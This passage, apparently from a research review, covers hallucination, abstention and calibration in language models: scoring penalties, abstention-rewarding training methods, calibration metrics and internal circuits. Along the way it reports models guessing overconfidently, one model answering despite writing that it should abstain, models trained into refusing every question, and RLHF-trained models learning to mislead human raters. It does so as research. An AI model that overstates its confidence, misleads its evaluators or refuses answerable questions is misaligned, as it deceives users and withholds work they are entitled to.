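| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 14 → 17 |

(The shares of wrong answers follow from the published accuracies and net scores.)

Without a stated rule, the check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but every model's accuracy fell, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would reject it. With a stated rule, the check improved the result in every case, including when there was no penalty for errors.

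The no-penalty result slightly favors the method because the check is different there. The model isn't allowed to abstain, so it picks the better of its two answers, and a drop in accuracy would be surprising. A penalty alone is also enough to make the original check useful, since the check raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 28 without any stated rule. The added benefit of the open rubric is that one system can do well whether or not wrong answers are penalized.

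### Whether models follow a stated penalty

The proposal works only if models change their behavior when the stakes change. The four models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at higher thresholds, with one exception, but not enough. At $t = 0.75$ and $t = 0.9$, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded much less to penalties for wrong answers. They told 11 models that a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and asked them to maximize the expected score. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which are now old. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, the models almost never abstained at any penalty. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, they never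 abstained in about 70,000 answers, although their error rates were between 6% and 36%. With a penalty of 100, even a model that is wrong only 6% of the time loses about 5 points per question on average.

Models did abstain more under a penalty on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and those of DeepSeek's chat model rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. This makes the exact zero on MedQA surprising enough that the experiment is worth repeating. The GPQA result also suggests why the two studies differ. SimpleQA's questions are obscure, so a model has more reason to doubt its answers, and the open rubric states the threshold, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues left the models to work it out from the penalty.

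One of their examples is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. On a word problem about two salaries, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the problem was ambiguous, that an error would lose 5 points, and that "I don't know" was the safest reply. It then answered 99,076.92, which Mohamadi and colleagues count as wrong. That total is correct if both salaries rose by 40%, a reasonable reading of the problem. The model still went against the risk assessment it had written, but an answer key can also penalize a defensible answer, and with a penalty of 100, each such case lowers the score sharply.

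A rise in abstentions doesn't prove that a model is following the rule either, because the model may be reacting to the prompt's wording. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of their training. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention at $t = 0.75$ from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 points.

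The models may also have misjudged their chances of being correct, so Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. But the result shows that a model can be given the probability and still fail to apply the rule.

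### Whether leaderboards cause hallucination

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests, including GPQA, the SWE-bench test of software repairs and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. In that test, a language model rates replies to real users' messages from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help with the problem gets a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

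The review shows what the tests reward, but not that their scores change how models behave. A leaderboard usually tests a model after its training has finished, and OpenAI's blog post concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues argue that the influence is indirect, because developers choose their data, algorithms and model versions with the scores in mind. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

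The evidence about rewards used in training is much better. Checked rewards usually follow the leaderboards' rule of giving no credit for "I don't know", but training uses the score to adjust the model's parameters directly. In the TruthRL experiments described below, a reward of this kind almost eliminated abstention.

Other evidence also suggests that leaderboards are not the main cause of guessing. Base models produce falsehoods before developers select them for their scores. And OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it had lower accuracy on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so a developer can accept a lower score in exchange for fewer errors. Better leaderboards would make that choice easier, but developers can change their training rewards without waiting for them.

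### Whether users would accept more refusals

The evidence on this is indirect. WildBench's scale implies that a flawed but useful reply is better than an unhelpful one. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one, but don't specify how much better it is. Kalai and colleagues admit that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a chatbot usually has to infer from the question how much an error would matter.

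Whether declining to answer helps users probably depends on how well the chatbot chooses which questions to decline. By abstaining on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini withheld one right answer for about every ten wrong ones, which seems worthwhile for almost any purpose. But a user who reads "I don't know" notices that an answer is missing and doesn't see the error the chatbot avoided.

Less selective methods are harder to defend. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) used prompts alone to make 11 models more cautious. Each model listed the information it needed for a question, rated its confidence in each item, and answered only if the average was at least 0.9. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, this reduced wrong answers from 13.1% to 8.9% on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, but it also reduced right answers from 86.9% to about 78.7%. The method lost about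 two right answers for each wrong one it removed, and Şenol counts about 69% of the abstentions as lost value. This trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. That may well be true for a question about medication, but few people would want the same trade for trivia.

### Making errors costly during training

Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that prompts can't undo habits that training has rewarded, so they changed the training reward. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. This is the threshold rule with $t = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. They trained a separate copy of the model for each value of $\lambda$.

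The first experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. With no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the test puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. These results conflict with a caption in the paper's appendix, which gives error rates of 10–15% even for the highest penalties.

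The second experiment used a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, and competition mathematics, with 3,994 problems for training and 2,538 for validation:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 was well worth adding, since it reduced wrong answers by about 5 points and right ones by only 1. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 reduced wrong answers by another 3.5 points but right ones by about 25, or seven right answers lost for each error avoided. Someone for whom an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good should still accept that, but most users wouldn't. The exact figures may be slightly too favorable, because Mohamadi and colleagues used the same validation problems to choose which saved version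 of each model to report.

They also tried to train one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, which is what an open-rubric test requires. Its abstentions rose with the penalty, but by only 8 points over the whole range, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

A system can also pass a question to another model when the first one abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each problem to the most cautious model first and passed it to a less cautious one whenever the reply was "I don't know". A chain of models trained with penalties of 10, 5, 2 and 1, in that order, got 88.5% of the mathematics problems right and 6.9% wrong. The model trained with a penalty of 1 did about as well on its own, so the chain added little here.

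### How a neutral score for abstaining changes training

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the reward on factual questions. Right answers earned +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know".

The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question. If one attempt invents an answer and another abstains, the two-valued reward gives both −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either. The three-valued reward gives the abstention a higher score, so abstaining becomes more likely. If another attempt is correct, it scores higher still, and the model learns to answer the question instead of abstaining.

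The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both from 2024, so the levels are out of date, but the comparison between rewards is still informative. These are averages over four sets of questions, with no documents to consult:

| Training | Llama right | Llama wrong | Llama abstained | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
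| SFT on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" examples | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 21.8% | 62.5% | 15.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Replacing the two-valued reward with the three-valued one cut Llama's wrong answers by 43 points and its right answers by 6. For Qwen, the drops were 58 and 10 points. This is the strongest evidence here that the scoring rule itself causes guessing, because Wei and colleagues gave the models the same questions and changed only the reward.

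SFT can also teach a model to abstain, as the third row shows. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, and if none was correct, they used "I don't know" as the example answer. Qwen then made about as few errors as with the three-valued reward but gave only about half as many right answers.

RLHF had no consistent effect. It raised Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 57.8% without documents, but lowered them from 54.1% to 49.6% with retrieved documents. The three-valued reward also did much better than RLHF with retrieved documents, cutting Llama's wrong answers to 18.8% and raising its right answers from 37.7% to 44.4%.

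The trained models still guess too often on the hardest questions. After TruthRL training, Llama without documents answered 8.2% of questions correctly and 16.0% incorrectly on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. It would have scored higher under its own training rule if it had abstained on every question.

### When training ends in constant refusal

If the penalty for errors is high enough, the safest policy is never to answer. In the logic-puzzle experiment, the model trained with $\lambda = 20$ ended up abstaining on everything. With $\lambda = 10$, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% partway through training and then fell to about 10%, so a model can sometimes recover from excessive caution.

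Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining and kept the others at +1 and −1. If abstaining earns $r$, answering pays when $p - (1-p) > r$, that is, when $p$ exceeds $(1+r)/2$. They trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on about 8,000 questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, with "I don't know" as an extra option:

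| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite right / wrong / abstained | Qwen right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Granite's collapse makes sense given its starting accuracy. Before training, it got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer. If it couldn't tell at all which questions it would get right, answering everything would earn an average of $2 \times 0.468 - 1$, or about −0.06, per question. That is better than abstaining when the reward for abstaining is −0.25, but not when it is 0 or +0.3. Such a model should therefore switch from answering everything to refusing everything as the abstention reward rises past −0.06, and Granite did nearly that.

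Qwen started at 67.5%, above all four thresholds, and never collapsed. At +0.3, it was right on 82% of the questions it still answered, which shows that it could to some extent tell the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Its wrong answers fell by 22 points compared with the untrained model without the extra option, but its right answers also fell by 20 points. The test had only about 100 questions, so a difference of a few points between rows could easily be chance, but the collapse is far too large to be explained that way.

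A model that always refuses is also hard to retrain with this method. If every attempt at a question is "I don't know", every attempt gets the same reward, and the algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce.

The reverse problem arises when a model almost never abstains before training. On a set of mathematics problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time. With eight attempts per problem, an abstention would appear in about one group in 400, so the reward for abstaining almost never applied. After training with that reward set to −0.25, Granite never abstained, although its share of right answers rose from 46% to 66%.

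Jha and colleagues got around this by first fine-tuning Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. The model that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong, so the extra step reduced right answers by 31 points and errors by 8. They describe the result as halving the errors for a loss of about 10 points in accuracy, which is roughly true relative to the untrained model. Marking the questions the model had got wrong, instead of choosing examples at random, didn't help. The model abstained in about 60% of its replies after fine-tuning, and in 96% with a reward of 0.

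Another option is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate program, a selector, to decide whether to show or withhold each answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares this approach with reinforcement learning. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector showed more answers than the original confidence filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. The paper does not claim reliable abstention across different sets of questions. A selector can't reduce the model's ability to answer, but it needs some signal that distinguishes the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

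## Whether a chatbot knows how sure it should be

A chatbot's own confidence can be a very poor guide to which of its answers are right. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at about 98 out of 100 on average but was right only about 82% of the time, according to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). Its ratings implied about one error in every 50 answers, but it made about nine.

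### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct, just as it should rain on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

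$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in group $b$, and $\text{conf}_b$ and $\text{acc}_b$ are that group's average confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
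| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.15, so the chatbot's confidence is off by 15 percentage points on average. The result depends partly on where the evaluator sets the boundaries between confidence groups.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. If the chatbot had given 60% confidence for all 20 answers, its ECE would be zero, because 12 of the 20 are right, but a user couldn't tell which answers to check. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) makes the same criticism of ECE and also reports the Brier score, which is the average of $(q-c)^2$, where $q$ is the confidence and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 if confidence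 carries no information and 1 if it separates right from wrong perfectly.

| Confidence for the three groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 70%, 40% | 0.15 | 0.259 | 0.63 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 70%, 60%, 40% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.63 |

The first and third rows contain the same information about which answers are doubtful. Someone who knew the chatbot's record could turn the first row into the third by reading "95%" as 70%, but no relabeling would improve the second row.

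### Three things called confidence

Suppose a user asks when a village church was built, and the chatbot replies, "The church was completed in 1842." If it answered the same question 100 times from scratch, it might give 1842 in 40 answers and other years in the rest. The probability of its answer is 40%. When the user asks how sure it is, it may say "95%", which is its stated confidence. How sure the answer sounds is separate from both numbers. The original sentence contains no "probably" or "I think", so most readers would take the date as settled.

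These three can disagree. The model generates its stated confidence as text, so it can write "95%" regardless of the probability it assigned to the date. The prose contains no number, so an evaluator has to decide how sure each sentence sounds before calculating an ECE for it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests avoiding this problem by testing "behavioral calibration", meaning whether a model answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold it was given.

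Preference training most directly affects the prose, because labelers read the prose and tend to prefer assertive answers. Its effects on the other two are easier to measure.

### What training does to the probability of an answer

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence, the GPT-4 test mentioned earlier. OpenAI gave GPT-4 part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each option from A to D. It plotted these probabilities against how often the options were correct, once for the base model and once for the model after further training, which included RLHF. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal line that represents perfect calibration, but the points depart from it after the further training, which OpenAI wrote in the caption "hurts calibration significantly".

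On multiple-choice exam questions, the two versions of GPT-4 performed equally well on average, so the model hadn't become less knowledgeable. The plots don't show which part of the later training made its confidence less accurate, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested open-ended answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They measured the model's confidence as the share of answers in the largest group. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with up to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. When base models answered directly, nearly all were well calibrated, including the smallest. Many of the chatbot versions were poorly calibrated, and typically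 overconfident.

One comparison comes close to isolating the effect of preference training. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral-7B, a 2023 model: the base model, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

Their explanation builds on the earlier point that a miscalibrated base model could still reduce its pretraining loss, so pretraining tends to correct the miscalibration. SFT uses the same kind of loss, but RLHF and DPO don't.

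Training for reward has the opposite effect, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that, given what the model has learned, there is a 60% probability that the church was built in 1842 and a 40% probability that it was built in 1843. The pretraining loss is lowest if the model gives the two years in those proportions, which would make it right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. If it always says 1842, it is right 60% of the time and gets more reward. Training for correct answers therefore makes this model more accurate but less calibrated.

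Someone who asks once is better off with the model that always says 1842. But a developer who asks it the question twice, and withholds the response if the two answers disagree, will no longer see any disagreement. Training can therefore hide doubt that repeated sampling would have revealed.

Step-by-step reasoning can also break calibration, even without preference training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned this way about mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts at a problem didn't reach it. Their theory predicts some miscalibration here, because a model can't adjust its confidence in an answer it hasn't worked out yet.

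The damage also appears to be reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took Qwen3-4B, a small model whose developer had used reinforcement learning as the last training stage, and trained it further with SFT, reinforcement learning or DPO on identical data. SFT brought the average ECE down to 0.034, with an AUROC of 0.879. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy. Ordinary SFT might not do as well, because these data included practice at judging its own answers on the tasks in the test.

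### What happens to stated confidence

Asking a chatbot to state its confidence as a number can partly get around the damaged probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* tested five early chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its probabilities, even after temperature scaling, a correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor. The earlier ChatGPT model showed a similar pattern.

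However, preference training can also inflate the confidence a model states. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attributes part of the problem to reward models that favor answers with high stated confidence, regardless of quality. Even a slight bias can have a large effect, because under the RLHF formula from the first section, a bonus of $b$ points for sounding sure multiplies the odds of a confident reply by $e^{b/\beta}$. For example, if a model initially states high confidence in half its answers, a bonus of 0.3 with a $\beta$ of 0.1 raises that share to 95%, for wrong answers as well as right ones. One remedy in the paper is to include stated confidence in the reward model's training data, so that the reward model can learn to give confident bad answers a low score. The experiments used Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, which are also old.

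The chat format may contribute too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared a model's confidence in the same answer when it was presented as the model's own and when it was presented as the user's. Chatbots were significantly more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, according to the summary in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). Sycophancy alone would produce the opposite pattern, since a sycophantic chatbot should be more confident in the user's answers.

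Models can also state overconfident numbers without preference training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked the base version of Qwen2.5-7B for its confidence on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. It answered 39.7% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.53. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base models they tested were calibrated, but they measured how often the models gave each answer rather than the confidence the models stated.

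### Stated confidence in current chatbots

In small models, stated confidence is often almost useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chatbots with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of a model's probabilities over possible next words separates right answers from wrong ones much better. So asking for a number, which worked well for GPT-4 in 2023, isn't reliable for every chatbot.

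Larger models vary a great deal. For a test published in July 2026, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private. Some involve spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic, and others ask for a particular word in a famous book, such as the fifth word of Chapter Seven of a Harry Potter novel. The last 50 are supposed to be unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model had to give an answer from A to D and the probability that it was right:

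| | Right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

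A program that picked options at random and always stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that because they were overconfident, even though all of them were right more than half the time.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank the models by Brier score and call Opus 4.6 the best calibrated. But that score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ties with Opus 4.6 despite a larger ECE, because it gets more answers right. Similarly, Opus 4.5 has a better Brier score than Opus 4.1, but its ECE is slightly worse. The clear improvement in calibration came with Opus 4.6, which was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question.

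The human result is weak evidence about people in general because it comes from one person, who had internet access and a minute per question. The "unknowable" questions were also easier to guess than intended. The better models stated 25% confidence on them but were right far more often than one time in four, so the answer options may have contained clues.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* tested newer models from six developers and also found large differences. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale. It was close to calibrated in the standard condition and mildly overconfident in a harder one where the evidence was buried. Both developers have since released newer models.

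These tests show that some current chatbots can say fairly accurately how likely they are to be right. They don't show what preference training contributed, because they cover only finished products, with no earlier version of the same model for comparison.

### Whether the model has a usable signal of its own ignorance

A model that gives 95% confidence for every answer might still contain better information about its chance of being right. To look for that information, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked language models whether an answer was true or false and used the probability of "true" as the confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites their work as evidence that a model's responses to such questions and its internal activity both help predict whether it is right.

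*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models' internal activity. While a model processes text, its state at each point is a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. The paper found one direction in this space that gave a well-calibrated estimate of whether the model would be right, and another that corresponded to the confidence the model stated. The two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (identical directions have a similarity of 1).

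That number alone is weak evidence, because two randomly chosen directions in such a space are usually almost perpendicular. The paper's intervention, which is stronger evidence, read the internal estimate and then shifted the model's state along the second direction until the stated confidence matched it. This substantially reduced calibration error in every model tested, so at least those models contained better information than their stated confidence conveyed.

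Other researchers have studied how a model comes to answer at all. Ferrando and colleagues (2024) and Anthropic (2025) examined mechanisms that register whether a model recognizes a person or thing. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this work as finding circuits that recognize entities and produce hallucinations when they misfire. For example, if a model has often read a scientist's name but never the title of her dissertation, recognizing the name could lead it to answer a question about the title.

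Nguyen and colleagues studied how ten open chatbots choose between answering and abstaining. The chatbots had 3 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. The tests used questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed, along with answerable questions for comparison.

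Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every possible next word or piece of a word. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among openings such as "The answer is" and subtracted the highest score among openings such as "Don't know". A positive difference means that the model leans towards answering, and the sign of the difference matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. The difference also helped to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models therefore had a good deal of relevant information before they began to write, but they still answered many questions that they should have declined.

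Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by putting an adjustable gate on each component of the model and training the gates to widen the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the gates towards open and, separately, towards closed, and kept the components whose gates resisted being moved. A median of 5.2% of components qualified. Those that favored answering tended to act earlier in the model's computation than those that favored abstaining, which often did not reverse the lean towards answering.

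They tested this account by amplifying each group of components up to threefold. They also trained a small separate classifier to decide from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer:

| | Answered an unanswerable question | Declined an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answering components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstaining components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |
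| Separate classifier | about 25% | 12.7% |

(The 25% follows from the classifier's published accuracy of 81.4%, if half the questions were answerable, as the other figures imply.)

Amplifying the abstaining components prevented about ten unsupported answers per 100 unanswerable questions but caused about ten needless refusals per 100 answerable ones. The model refused more often without getting better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The classifier did improve that distinction, but most of its benefit came from fewer needless refusals, and it removed only about one in six of the unsupported answers.

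When Nguyen and colleagues removed the "answering" components, the models answered more often and the AUROC fell by 0.17. This complicates the idea of two opposing groups, because the "answering" components must do more than push towards an answer. They also carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question.

The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when an obscure person was born. A circuit that detects a missing document may not help when the chatbot doesn't remember a fact, so the study is evidence of a usable signal for only one kind of ignorance.

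### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also train the model to state its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, considers what could be wrong with it and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

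$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

An answer given with full confidence scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0.

To see what this encourages, let $p$ be the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and reduces the reward otherwise, so the average reward is highest when the stated probability is the true one. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.09 if the stated probability is 30%, but −0.33 if it is 95%.

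When the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is $p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward of only $-(q-c)^2$ wouldn't ensure this. A model with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.24 on average for giving its best answer with honest confidence, but 0 for giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding the point for correctness removes this incentive to answer wrongly, because the honest answer then earns 0.36 on average and the deliberate error still earns 0.

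RLCR still favors answering over abstaining. If "I don't know" earned 0, any answer with some chance of being right would earn more on average, since $p^2$ is positive. A model that is 5% sure would therefore earn the most by giving its guess and saying "5%". An application could then hide every answer below 75%, and another application could choose a different limit for the same model. The reward for abstaining in the previous section instead builds one limit into the model during training. But RLCR protects users only if they see the stated confidence or something acts on it.

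Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, from which they had removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create real uncertainty. They compared RLCR with an ordinary checked reward. They also trained a separate classifier to estimate whether the ordinary model's answers were right:

| Training | HotpotQA right | HotpotQA ECE | Six other tests, right | Six other tests, ECE | Six other tests, AUROC |
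|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the ordinary reward, the model got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. On the other tests, it got 46% wrong and had an ECE of 0.46. These matching figures and the AUROC of 0.50 are what one would expect from a model that nearly always says it is 100% sure. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

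The classifier came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, so a developer could get most of that benefit without changing the model that writes the answers. RLCR was better at separating right from wrong answers on the other tests, and it doesn't need a second large model.

In a similar experiment with mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy. Damani and colleagues also checked whether the improvement came from the reward or just from asking the model to consider its doubts. Adding that step to the model with the ordinary reward lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

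The trained model's confidence was much less reliable outside the subject it had trained on. Its expected calibration error (ECE) there was 0.21, meaning that its confidence still differed from its accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. When it gave several contradictory answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

The method also needs questions whose answers a program or another model can check. The experiments used a single 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 that had no preference training. In a recipe like Amazon's, RLHF comes last, so a reward model that gives higher scores to answers with high stated confidence could undo what RLCR taught. Damani and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive RLHF.

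## Why human raters reward convincing wrong answers

When a labeler compares two answers, the more convincing one isn't always the more accurate one. If a reward model learns from many such choices, preference training could make a chatbot more persuasive without making it more truthful. The argument has four steps:

1. Raters can't check every claim in an answer.
2. They therefore judge partly by how assured and how long the answer is, and by whether it agrees with the user.
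3. The reward model learns to give points for these cues.
4. Training against the reward model makes the cues more common in the chatbot's answers.

Any of these steps could fail. Most of the experiments were run in 2023 and 2024 on models that are now old, though this matters less for the first two steps, which depend on people at least as much as on models.

### Assured answers hide their errors

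Checking an answer with 30 claims would take an hour at two minutes per claim. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies often collect feedback from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on an evaluation.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied what raters notice. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts, most of them by early chatbots, for ten types of error, and another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would therefore learn to discourage "I don't know" more strongly than a false answer. The crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than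 about refusals (0.94), which are easy to see.

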